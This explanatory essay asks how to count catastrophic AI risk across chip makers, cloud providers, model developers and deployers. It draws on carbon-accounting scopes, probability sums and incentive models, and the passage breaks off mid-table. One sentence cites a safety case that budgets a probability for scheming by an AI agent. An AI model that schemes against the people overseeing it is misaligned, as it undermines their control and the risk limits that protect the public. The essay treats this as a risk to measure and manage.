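# Double counting of catastrophic AI risk across chip makers, cloud providers, developers and deployers

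## The AI supply chain and the accounting of emissions

Double counting means entering the same quantity in more than one party's account. In climate policy the quantity is a tonne of greenhouse gas, and companies, governments and accountants have argued for decades about which of the firms that help make a product should be responsible for its emissions. AI raises the same question because several companies help make and run almost every system in use. If a system could cause a catastrophe, a regulator or a court could hold any of them responsible for the same risk.

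*AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a short supply chain in which one organisation trains a large language model, a program that learns from text how to produce text, and a second, the maker of a healthcare app, trains that model further for its own purpose. The developer of the original model usually rents computing power from a cloud provider, which buys processors for its data centres from a chip maker. Suppose that doctors across a country use the app to set drug doses, and that experts put the chance of a hidden fault killing thousands of patients at one in 100,000 a year. All four companies contributed to the app and its risk, so the question is which of them should record that risk in its accounts.

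Existing proposals address the related questions of who should estimate and manage catastrophic AI risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) assigns the estimation to the developers of the most advanced models rather than the companies that use those models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces how six such risks lead to harm, finds that many of them lie outside developers' control, and calls for risk management at every level of the chain. But a company can be the right one to estimate a risk, or to work on reducing it, without being responsible for all of it.

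### The four roles in the chain

An AI supply chain is the set of companies behind an AI system in use. At the upstream end, chip makers design and manufacture the processors that AI needs. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC among them. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run the data centres and rent out capacity for training and running models. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral train the models and sell access to them. At the downstream end, a deployer uses a model in a product, a service or an internal process. The maker of the dosing app is a deployer, and so is a bank that sorts loan applications with a model it did not train.

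Many firms do several of these jobs. OpenAI develops models and also deploys them in its own chatbot. Google rents out computing capacity and trains its own models. Cen (2025), in a talk also called *AI Supply Chains*, gave the example of Mistral running on Google's cloud, which makes Google a supplier to a competitor. Charges on "the cloud provider" and "the developer" can therefore fall on two companies or on the same one.

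The ties between the companies also differ in strength. Deployers often build an app around the peculiarities of one model, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that moving such an app to another developer's model may be costly. Such a deployer would find it hard to refuse new terms from its supplier.

The AI supply chain includes many organisations besides chip makers, cloud providers, developers and deployers. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model developers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations, including investors, data suppliers, universities and public bodies. They describe the result as a network because money and data also flow back upstream. They warn that responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce a system, and they say their map is incomplete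 because public documents omit private deals. Cen had already found that confidentiality clauses hide much of what passes between two companies, and that a firm's press release may describe a relationship differently from its filings with the US securities regulator. Outsiders trying to trace a risk from company to company can therefore see only some of the relationships they need.

### Risk budgets

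For accounting purposes, catastrophic risk is the yearly probability of a very large harm, such as mass deaths, traceable to a given AI system or group of systems. A risk budget is a ceiling on the total catastrophic risk a society accepts, divided among those who create the risk. If the ceiling is one in 10,000 a year, the dosing app, at one in 100,000, uses a tenth of the budget. Ten such systems fill it, because the combined probability of independent failures is very nearly the sum of the individual probabilities when these are so small. If all four companies behind each app report the full figure and a regulator adds up the reports, a single app appears to use four tenths of the budget. Three apps appear to exceed it, although their combined risk is only three in 100,000.

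Other industries have related numerical limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures of an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) converts to once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. In British nuclear power, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Both limits apply per unit of activity, either an hour of flight or a year of one plant's operation. If flight hours double at the permitted failure rate, the expected number of catastrophic failures also doubles, even if every airline complies. A risk budget is stricter because it limits the total risk from all activity.

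Campos and colleagues come close to the idea. They define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, and they want regulators to set it through a democratically legitimate process. AI companies have been slow to state a comparable tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published safety policies, none of which expressed risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Many firms rely on marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they have no common baseline. Such figures are useless for a budget because if every developer measures its new model against its rivals' latest models, each can report an increase near zero while the total risk climbs.

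*CENTRY* (2026) proposes separate maximum risks for the datasets, the hardware and the models in an AI system. It adds the three limits to get a total budget *B* and requires the system's actual risk *R* to satisfy *R* ≤ *B*. It also notes that a system can stay within the total budget even if one component exceeds its limit, since unused budget for the hardware may offset an excess in the model. However, these limits apply to components, not companies. A developer may buy some of its data from one firm and gather the rest itself, so someone still has to decide which company to count each part under.

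### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Greenhouse gas accounting faced that decision a quarter of a century ago. Its most widely used rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol). The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, which convene the protocol, launched it in 1998, according to its *Standard Development Plan* (2026). The vocabulary of scopes followed in 2001. Condon recalls in *What's Scope 3 Good For?* that attention at first went mainly to companies' own emissions, because heavy emitters expected to have to trade in carbon markets, and that investors later drew attention to the supply chain.

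The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the current definitions of the three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from operations that the reporting company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys. Scope 3, which has fifteen categories, covers all other indirect emissions in the company's value chain, upstream among its suppliers and downstream among its customers.

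If a diesel delivery truck releases 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years, the haulage company that operates it reports 20 tonnes a year under scope 1, because it burns the fuel. The company that sold the diesel reports the same 20 tonnes under scope 3, in the category "use of sold products". The truck maker uses that category too, but under the rules it counts emissions over the truck's expected lifetime, so it reports 200 tonnes in the year of the sale. After ten years, the three companies have reported a total of 600 tonnes for a truck that released 200. Persefoni, which sells carbon accounting software, also includes the firm that sent the goods and the firm that ordered them, since both count the trip's emissions as well.

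When a haulage company charges an electric truck, the power station's emissions are scope 1 for the company that runs the station, scope 2 for the haulage company, and scope 3 for the truck maker.

The rules forbid a company from counting the same tonne in both scope 1 and scope 3 of its inventory. They allow different companies to count the same tonne, because the truck maker and the haulage company can each cut the emissions in a different way. They also warn readers not to add up scope 3 figures from several companies to get a region's total. Condon reports that many people consider the overlap a strength of the system, but Gillenwater (2024) objects in *Myth busting* that scope 3 does not measure anything comparable to scopes 1 and 2.

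### Where the rules stand

The GHG Protocol published its Scope 3 Standard in 2011 and is now revising it. Its March 2026 progress update, *Scope 3 Standard Revisions*, presents draft text from a 65-member working group. Under the draft, companies would have to include at least 95% of required scope 3 emissions and separate their figures by the type of data used. A sixteenth category would cover activities that the existing fifteen miss, including those of insurers. These changes would make each company's account more complete but would not change the overlap between companies. The draft may still change and is not yet open for comment.

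A larger change came on 29 July 2026, when the GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, the International Organization for Standardization's equivalent, into a single corporate standard. It plans to consult the public on a draft in the second quarter of 2027 and, according to its development plan, to publish the final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, reported that the GHG Protocol had been due to publish a draft of its general corporate standard in the second quarter of 2026 but postponed it to wait for the joint draft.

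The joint standard may also change what a company reports. Under the proposal in the July announcement, a company would publish three statements. The first would give the physical emissions of its operations and value chain, the second would give the emissions tied to market instruments such as certificates, and the third would estimate how the company's own actions and investments had changed emissions. The proposal implies that one number cannot serve every purpose. This applies equally to AI, where the figure that shows which risks a company is connected with need not be the figure that determines what it pays.

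These details matter more than they did in 2011 because governments have begun to write the scopes into law. California is preparing rules that will require companies to disclose all three. According to the development plan, more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting, or have proposed to adopt, an international disclosure standard that relies on the GHG Protocol's method. Ownership of each tonne is still disputed, and Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard About*, writes that the debate could reshape climate policy.

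### Production-based and consumption-based accounting

In a second dispute, mostly about countries, both sides assume that every tonne should have exactly one owner. Suppose a builder in Denmark buys a steel beam from a mill in India that released two tonnes of carbon dioxide in making it. Production-based accounting assigns emissions to whoever releases them, so the two tonnes belong to India. Consumption-based accounting assigns them to whoever consumes the product, so they belong to Denmark. The national inventories that governments file under the United Nations climate convention use the production method.

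If every country uses the same method, each tonne is counted once and the world total is correct. Mixing the two methods causes errors. If India reports by production and Denmark by consumption, both countries count the beam's two tonnes, and if India reports by consumption and Denmark by production, neither counts them.

Scope 1 is production-based accounting at the company level. The scope 1 emissions of every company, public body and household in the world add up to the actual total. Under scope 3, the seller and the buyer can both count the same tonne, which is how the truck's 200 tonnes became 600.

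### Four answers for the AI supply chain

The truck's emissions clearly belong in one company's scope 1, because they leave through one exhaust pipe. The dosing app has no single point of release. A fault could arise when the developer trains the model, when the app maker adapts it, or only from the combination of the two, and the chip maker and cloud provider supplied the computing power for all of it. It is therefore worth comparing four answers to the question of whose accounts should include the risk.

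A full count assigns the whole risk to each of the four companies, just as the haulage company, the truck maker and the diesel seller are each assigned all of the truck's emissions. A rule modelled on production-based or consumption-based accounting assigns the whole risk to one end of the chain. So does ledger accounting, in which each seller passes its recorded emissions to the buyer. Split shares assign each company a part of the risk, and the parts add up to the actual total. A point-of-control charge applies to the company that can reduce a given part of the risk, and covers only that part.

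## How one catastrophe comes to be counted several times

In a made-up chain of four companies, a deployer sells biologists a research assistant that uses a developer's model. The developer runs the model in a cloud provider's data centre, on processors from a chip maker. The chance that someone uses the assistant to make a weapon that kills thousands of people is 10 in 100,000 each year. If one unit of risk is a yearly probability of one in 100,000, the assistant carries 10 units, ten times as much as the dosing app.

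Suppose a regulator asks a chip maker, a cloud provider, a developer and a deployer for the catastrophic risk of the AI systems they all help to make or run. Each correctly reports 10 units. Adding up the reports gives 40 units, four times the actual risk.

### Scopes for catastrophic risk

Researchers already apply the three scopes to AI's greenhouse gas emissions. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) puts backup diesel generators and leaking coolant in scope 1, the electricity for training and running models in scope 2, and the manufacture of hardware and data centres in scope 3. Scope 1 emissions are usually minimal for AI systems, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and published assessments rarely quantify scope 3.

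No published scheme appears to apply the scopes to catastrophic AI risk, so the transfer is an analogy. For the developer in the example, it might look like this:

| Scope | Greenhouse gases | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel burned and coolant leaked at the developer's own sites | Harm from models that the developer runs itself |
| 2 | Generation of the electricity it buys | Harm that depends on the computing power it rents |
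| 3, upstream | Manufacture of the hardware it uses | Harm that starts with a supplier, such as a flaw in a processor |
| 3, downstream | Customers' use of its products | Harm from deployers' products that use its models |

The research assistant fits several rows. The developer could enter the 10 units under scope 1 because it runs the model, under scope 2 because the model needs rented processors, or under scope 3 because the harm would come through a customer's product. The GHG Protocol forbids a company from counting the same tonne under both scope 1 and scope 3, but the developer would have no obvious way to choose between them.

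Like the dosing app, the assistant has no single point of release. Its dangerous answer would come from the developer's model, running on the cloud provider's machines, through the deployer's product. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, looks for three parties behind each harm: the deployer that used the system, the provider that put it on the market, and the upstream provider of the part that failed or through which the harm occurred. A single incident can therefore count against three companies.

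Sometimes no part fails on its own, but a risk arises from the interaction of several companies' technologies and may appear only once the system is in use. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), it is then incoherent to hold one member of the chain responsible for the whole. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned web page from the Delegation Risk Framework that compares carbon budgets with AI risk budgets, says it is clear who emits carbon dioxide but less clear whether the developer, the deployer, the user or the infrastructure provider "owns" an AI risk.

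Scope 2 has a different weakness. A company can estimate the emissions from its electricity by multiplying the kilowatt-hours it bought by the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. Computing power has no comparable risk per hour, because the same processor can run a weather forecast or the research assistant. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) nevertheless proposes tradable permits for the computing power that developers use in high-stakes training. Cloud providers already meter computing power, so a regulator could verify it much as it verifies emissions at a smokestack. But Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" and would scale each developer's permit requirement up or down after independent safety evaluations. Most of the disagreement would be about that adjustment, which is a judgement about risk rather than a measurement.

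The chip maker's downstream scope 3 resembles that of the fossil fuel companies Columbia Law School gives as an example, because both sell products that do their damage when other companies use them. However, a tonne of a given coal releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, so a coal company can estimate its scope 3 from its sales. A chip maker can infer little about risk from its sales unless it also knows what its customers do with the chips.

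### Several things have to go wrong together

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the harm from data centres' greenhouse gas emissions as a continuous process with no single triggering event. Each tonne adds a little to the harm, regardless of what happens to the other tonnes.

The weapon in the example requires several conditions at the same time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on the people who misuse them and on the weaknesses of whatever they attack. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) expresses this as a product of three probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

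P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The same method works for the research assistant, with terms for computing power and for a failed safeguard:

*R* = P(computing power) × P(capability | computing power) × P(safeguard fails | capability) × P(harmful use | safeguard fails)

Suppose the computing power is certain to be available, so the first probability is 1. There is a 10% chance that the model can help design the weapon. If it can, there is a 2% chance in a given year that the safeguards against such requests fail. If they fail, there is a 5% chance that someone exploits the failure and succeeds. The annual probability is 1 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 10 units.

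If any one of the four probabilities falls to zero, the whole product is zero. The chip maker and the cloud provider supply the computing power, the developer creates the capability, and the deployer runs the safeguards and chooses its customers. Any of the four companies could therefore have removed all 10 units. One way to measure a company's share is to compare the risk with and without its contribution:

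share = (*R* with the company − *R* without it) ÷ *R* with the company = (10 − 0) ÷ 10 = 100%

The four shares add up to 400%, and the four reports to 40 units.

This calculation assumes that nobody replaces the company that withdraws. If a rival would sell the cloud provider equally good processors, the probability that computing power is available stays at 1, and the chip maker's withdrawal doesn't reduce the risk. The chip maker's share is then zero, even though the model runs on its processors.

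Double counting also affects risk reductions. If the developer halves the chance of the dangerous capability, from 10% to 5%, the risk falls from 10 units to 5. It falls by the same amount if the deployer instead halves the chance of a safeguard failure, from 2% to 1%. If both act, the risk falls to 2.5 units, a reduction of 7.5. But if each company took credit for 5 units, their claimed reductions would add up to the full 10.

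A truck's emissions are also the product of three factors: the distance it travels, the fuel it burns per kilometre and the carbon in each litre. If any of these were zero, the truck would emit nothing. Accountants can still assign each tonne to a single owner because they agree to count it at the exhaust pipe, but there is no such convention for AI risk.

Epidemiologists face a version of this problem when a disease has several causes. *Sufficient component cause simulations* describes a framework in which no single cause produces a disease. The disease occurs only when every cause in a complete set is present. If researchers calculate each cause's share of cases separately, the shares can add up to more than 100%. To prevent this, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives each class of complete sets a weight, and the weights sum to 100%. The equivalent for AI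 would assign the 10 units to the chain as a whole, without determining the chip maker's share.

### Limits of the product

The formula is accurate only if its conditional probabilities are. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software evade detection. Suppose safeguards fail in 0.5% of all AI models but in 2% of those with the dangerous capability. An analyst who used the general figure for the research assistant would get 2.5 units instead of 10. Checking for such links soon becomes laborious, because going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from 10 to 45.

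Combinations also matter within a single model. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a capability that raises no concern on its own may do so when combined with another capability or with access to the right tools. Assessing each capability separately would miss this.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that deliberate misuse, organisational failure and a gradual loss of human influence may involve different combinations of factors. The research assistant is dangerous because someone might misuse it, whereas the dosing app could kill patients without anyone intending harm. The app would therefore need a different product of terms, perhaps including a hidden fault, a failed test and a doctor who follows the wrong dose. A system with several routes to disaster has a separate product for each.

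*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) rejects giving each part of a system its own risk and adding up the risks, because safety is a property of the whole system and separate checks on the parts do not establish it. *CENTRY* does add risks from datasets, hardware and models, but it calls the sum an operational allocation and does not claim that the three parts are causally independent. The rating procedure determines which part is assigned any risk that comes from their interaction. Such figures can help divide a budget, but they are not evidence of how much of the risk the hardware caused.

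A court would have the same trouble. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a hypothetical case in which one company provides training data, a second trains a model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. It concludes that each company's proportional contribution would be difficult to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders often cannot trace a harm to a specific design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

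Necessity is also a poor guide to what people regard as fair. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little to infrastructure providers, although models cannot run without infrastructure. They evidently did not think everyone who could have prevented a harm is equally responsible for it.

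### Overlap between chains

Suppose the chip maker supplies five chains instead of one, each with its own cloud provider, developer and deployer, and each with 10 units of risk. If the five risks are separate, the actual total is about 50 units. If every company reports the full risk of each chain it belongs to, the chip maker reports 50 units and the other fifteen companies report 10 each. The reports add up to 200 units, about four times the actual total.

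The chip maker's own figure contains no double counting, because the chip maker contributes to five different risks. The figure is large because the chip maker has many customers. If a charge were based on this figure, a company could therefore face the largest bill in the industry without being especially careless.

A regulator could avoid the fourfold total by accepting only one report from each chain, but the chains may also overlap with each other. Suppose 2 of the 10 units in each of five chains come from the same possible attack, which would exploit a processor flaw to disable the safeguards of all five systems at once. The five reports add up to 50 units but count the attack five times. Counting it once gives 8 units for each chain plus 2 for the attack, or 42.

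Models that many companies share can create the same overlap. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026), which covers carbon and water rather than catastrophic risk, cites 146 documented derivatives of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets others download and modify. Meta reports that training the original models released about 2,290 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. If all 146 derivatives included that training in their own footprints, those emissions would be counted as about 334,000 tonnes. A dangerous flaw in the original models could likewise appear in 146 risk reports.

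Percentages calculated separately can add up to too much even when the hazards don't overlap. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two hazards in which no worker is exposed to both. Separate calculations attribute about 17% of cancers to the first hazard and about 38% to the second, or 54% in total before rounding. Together the hazards account for only about 44%. Each separate calculation leaves the other hazard's extra cases out of the total number of cancers, so each hazard appears to cause a larger share than it does. Developers could make the same mistake when estimating their own share of all AI risk if they leave their rivals' contributions out of the total.

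### Why tonnes add and probabilities only roughly do

If one power station releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and another releases three, the total is five tonnes. It makes no difference how large the quantities are or whether the power stations have anything to do with each other. Probabilities follow a different rule. For two possible catastrophes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

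The subtraction is necessary because a year in which both happen would otherwise count twice.

The subtraction hardly matters when risks are small and independent. If two separate chains each carry 10 units of risk, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or a thousandth of a unit. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore 19.999 units, compared with a simple sum of 20.

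Adding the probabilities doesn't work when the risks are large. If two independent chains each had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, the sum would be 120%, which is impossible as a probability. The chance that both cause one is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and subtracting that from the sum gives an 84% chance of at least one catastrophe.

Adding probabilities can count the same catastrophe twice, even when they are small, if the risks are connected. The attack on the processors has a probability of 2 units in each of two chains, and it always affects both. P(A and B) is therefore also 2 units, so the correct total is 2 rather than 4. A regulator that adds up small probabilities needs to know whether they describe the same event.

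One solution is to measure expected harm instead of the probability of at least one catastrophe. *CENTRY* defines risk this way, multiplying the harm of each outcome by its probability. Expected harms from separate events add exactly, even when the probabilities are large. If each of the two 60% events would kill 10,000 people, and the deaths do not overlap, the expected total is 12,000 deaths. But an event that appears in two accounts still counts twice.

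The simple sum can overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe but never understate it, so it is a cautious way to divide a risk ceiling. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a company it calls RobotCorp. The case allows a probability of less than 1 in 20,000 for harms without human malice, and allots 1 in 40,000 each to mistakes and to scheming by an AI agent. If both limits hold, the total stays below 1 in 20,000, even if the same conditions make both more likely.

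RobotCorp can divide its ceiling this way because either a mistake or scheming could cause harm alone. A fault tree is a diagram that works back from an accident to its causes. Engineers use its OR gates to join causes that can each produce the accident alone, and its AND gates to join causes that must coincide, as in the research assistant's catastrophe. A regulator could still assign 2.5 units to each company, but no test of the processors would confirm that figure.

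### Three demands that conflict

*Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) discusses the ecological footprint, which measures the land needed to support an activity, using the example of food in a glass jar. A sand mine uses 8 hectares, the glassmaker 0.4, and the container maker and the food manufacturer 0.2 each. The actual total is 8.8 hectares.

Suppose everyone in the chain reports the land that they and their suppliers used. The mine reports 8 hectares, the glassmaker 8.4, the container maker 8.6, and the food manufacturer and the final consumer 8.8 each. The reports add up to 42.6 hectares, because the mine's 8 hectares appear in all five.

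The draft standards for ecological footprints required that producers as well as consumers be able to have accounts, that there be no double counting, and that each footprint cover the product's full life cycle. Lenzen and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, only two of these requirements can hold at once. If *n* parties each record the full total *T*, their accounts add up to *nT*, which equals *T* only when *n* is 1.

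In the AI supply chain, the same three demands are that every company has an account, that the accounts add up to the correct total, and that each account covers the whole chain. Each of the first three answers to double counting gives up one of these demands. The table applies these answers to the research assistant, with the deployer as the chosen end of the chain and, for simplicity, equal shares.

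| Rule | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Developer | Deployer | Sum | Demand given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | A correct total |
| One end of the chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | An account for every company |
| Split shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | The whole chain in each account |

Production-based accounting is harder to apply to AI risk than the table suggests. For the glass jar, each producer's account contains the land used on its own site, and the accounts add up correctly. They don't cover the product's life cycle, however, so the food manufacturer's 0.2 hectares leave out the mine. The research assistant's risk can't be divided by site, because none of the four companies produces a separate part of the 10 units. To use a production-based rule, a regulator would first have to name one company as the producer of the risk. The other three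 would then have empty accounts, just as they do when the deployer is assigned all 10 units.

Lenzen and colleagues prefer to split the footprint among the firms, basing each firm's share on the value it adds. Every stage of the jar's production then appears somewhere in the accounts, although no single account shows all of it.

A point-of-control charge does not have to meet any of the three demands, because it applies to the reduction a company could make rather than accounting for the whole risk. The developer that could halve the chance of the dangerous capability and the deployer that could halve its safeguard failures might each face a charge on 5 units, even though together they could remove only 7.5.

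## The case for charging every party the full risk

Under a full count, the accounts for the research assistant add up to 40 units of risk instead of 10. People who defend counting greenhouse gases this way accept a wrong total because the method gives every company that could cut an emission a reason to cut it.

### Double counting by design

The World Resources Institute's *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting* describes double counting as one of the GHG Protocol's "greatest strengths". The institute is a convener of the protocol and is defending its own rules against ledger accounting, which gives each tonne of emissions one owner at a time. In its example of a delivery truck, the haulage company can plan better routes and choose cleaner vehicles, the truck maker can build more efficient or electric trucks, and the energy provider can look for low-carbon sources.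 If only the haulage company had to report the emissions, the truck maker could keep selling inefficient engines without reporting any of the emissions from their use.

Condon quotes the consulting firm McKinsey's description of the overlap as "a feature, not a bug" and gives the example of an oil well, whose emissions can appear in the accounts of the oil company, its shareholders, the bank that lent the money, the insurer, and the maker of the cars that burn the oil. Far fewer companies insure oil wells than buy oil, so pressure on insurers may achieve more than pressure on customers. Accounts that left out the insurers would hide that opportunity.

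Many companies object that they can't control emissions outside their own operations. Condon answers with cases where they evidently have some influence. Walmart announced in 2017 that it aimed to cut a billion tons of emissions from its supply chain by 2030, and later arranged cheaper bank finance for suppliers with more ambitious climate goals. Purchasing contracts at the software company Salesforce require suppliers to provide carbon-neutral products or buy offsets. In a 2021 survey for the bank Standard Chartered, 78% of multinational companies planned by 2025 to drop suppliers that endangered their climate plans. Most of this evidence is targets and plans rather than measured cuts, and it concerns suppliers more than customers. Condon also says control varies with a company's market power and industry.

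The argument also applies to AI if each company in the chain has some safety measure of its own. For the research assistant, the chip maker might design processors that resist tampering, and the cloud provider might check who rents large amounts of capacity. The developer might remove material on dangerous pathogens from the training data, and the deployer might verify that its customers are working biologists. If the deployer alone carried the 10 units, the other three would save nothing by acting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to make the same point, that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party not exposed to the loss is likely to invest too little in prevention. The same passage recommends placing liability on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, which might be just one company.

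A deployer that carried all the risk might not know what the risks were. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, knowledge of risks often stays inside the company that created them, probably because of commercial confidentiality. If the full risk were also counted against the developer, the developer would have less reason to keep quiet about a weakness that the deployer could fix.

However, the World Resources Institute is defending double counting in emissions reports, not in charges. It says double counting matters if each tonne is meant to have a single owner, but not if the aim is to help companies manage emissions across their value chains. A company that only reports 10 units of risk pays nothing for them. The case for charging the company for that risk comes from the economics of teams.

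### How shared charges weaken the incentive

Dillbary (2013), in *Tortfest*, describes four bystanders, each of whom could prevent an expected harm of $100 by spending $60. Someone should act, because the precaution costs less than the harm. But if the law splits liability equally, each bystander expects to pay only $25 and saves money by doing nothing.

The same thing happens with precautions that a company can take in larger or smaller amounts. Let *H* be the cost of a catastrophe in dollars and *p*(*e*) its yearly probability, which depends on the safety efforts *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on of the *n* companies in the chain. Company *i* pays a share *sᵢ* of the expected harm, plus the cost *cᵢ*(*eᵢ*) of its own effort. It therefore tries to minimise

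*sᵢ* × *H* × *p*(*e*) + *cᵢ*(*eᵢ*)

Society bears all of the harm and the cost of everyone's effort, so it would want to minimise

*H* × *p*(*e*) + *c*₁(*e*₁) + … + *cₙ*(*eₙ*)

In both cases the best level of effort is the one at which a little more would cost exactly as much as it saved. Write ∂*p*/∂*eᵢ* for the change in the probability when company *i* alone makes slightly more effort, and *cᵢ*′ for the extra cost. The change in probability is negative, hence the minus signs:

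For society: −*H* × ∂*p*/∂*eᵢ* = *cᵢ*′(*eᵢ*)

For company *i*: −*sᵢ* × *H* × ∂*p*/∂*eᵢ* = *cᵢ*′(*eᵢ*)

The two conditions are the same only if *sᵢ* = 1. For every company to make the right effort, each must pay for the whole expected harm, so the charges add up to *n* times that harm. If the shares add up to 1 instead, at most one company can have the full incentive, and if one does, the others have none.

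This result comes from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982), which considers people who produce something together and share the proceeds. Each member supplies all of their own extra effort but receives only part of the benefit, so everyone works too little. Holmstrom concludes that the team needs an outsider to run an incentive scheme that does not balance the budget, meaning the payments do not add up to what the team produces. For a shared harm, the members pay instead of being paid, and the outsider collects more in total than the harm.

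A more complicated formula doesn't help, as Border (2004) shows in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes that fills in Holmstrom's proof. Suppose the team's output falls slightly and nobody can tell who slacked. To deter slacking, the scheme has to cut each of the *n* members' pay by at least what that member would gain by slacking. Total pay would have to fall by about *n* times the lost output, but if pay always equals output, it can fall only by the lost output. Border's solution is to pay each member a fixed bonus if the team reaches its best output and nothing if it falls short. The bonuses add up to less than the output, so some of the money leaves the team.

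The proof assumes that nobody outside the team can observe how hard each member works. A regulator that could check every company's precautions might require them directly, and wouldn't need to charge any company for the whole risk.

Suppose a developer and a deployer each choose a level of safety effort *e*. Each unit of effort reduces the expected harm by $10 million a year, and effort costs $5*e*² million. Under full charges, each company gains 10*e* − 5*e*² from its own effort, which is greatest at *e* = 1. Together they reduce the harm by $20 million at a cost of $10 million, for a net gain of $10 million. Under half shares, each gains only 5*e* − 5*e*², which is greatest at *e* = 0.5. Together they then reduce the harm by $10 million at a cost of $2.5 million, for a net gain of $7.5 million, a quarter less than under full charges.

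The two reductions in this example add up, but the research assistant's do not. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, so each unit of risk is $1 million a year in expected harm. The developer can halve the chance of the dangerous capability for $3 million, and the deployer can halve the chance of a safeguard failure for $4 million. The developer's measure removes 5 units. After that, the deployer's would remove only 2.5 more, which isn't worth its cost. It is best for only the developer to act, at a total cost of $8 million including the remaining harm.

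Under half shares, neither company acts, because each would save only $2.5 million. Under full charges, the developer saves $5 million by acting, and once it has acted, the deployer correctly doesn't take its own measure. But if the deployer acts first, the developer has no reason to act, and the total cost is $9 million. Full charges give each company the right incentive given what the others are doing, but they don't guarantee that the company with the cheapest measure acts first.

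In economic models of the AI industry, too, suppliers that don't bear the cost of accidents may do too little to prevent them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider's safety work benefits all of them, but it captures only the share of that benefit that it can negotiate in fees. It may therefore invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The model covers smaller, more frequent errors and excludes catastrophic risk.

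*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak safety rules for the specialists who adapt a model, with none for its creator, can make the finished product less safe. It also finds that suitable standards for both work better than standards for only one. Tsoy's model does not reproduce the harmful effect of weak rules, which Tsoy attributes to the earlier model's simplified costs and lack of competition between downstream firms. Both models support regulating suppliers as well as their customers, but neither tests charging every party the full risk.

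### When a worthwhile system closes

Charging every party the full risk can make a system unprofitable even when it is worth running. Suppose the developer and deployer's system has an expected harm of $40 million a year without any safety effort, and customers pay $45 million a year for it, which is also what it is worth to them. If both companies make one unit of effort, the expected harm falls to $20 million. Society's net gain is then $15 million a year, after subtracting $20 million in expected harm and $10 million in effort from the $45 million in value. But each company is charged the full $20 million, so together they spend $40 million on charges and $10 million on effort. They would lose $5 million a year, so they close the system.

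| Rule (millions of dollars a year) | Remaining harm | Charges after any rebate | Cost of effort | Left for the companies | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 40 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Half shares | 30 | 30 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
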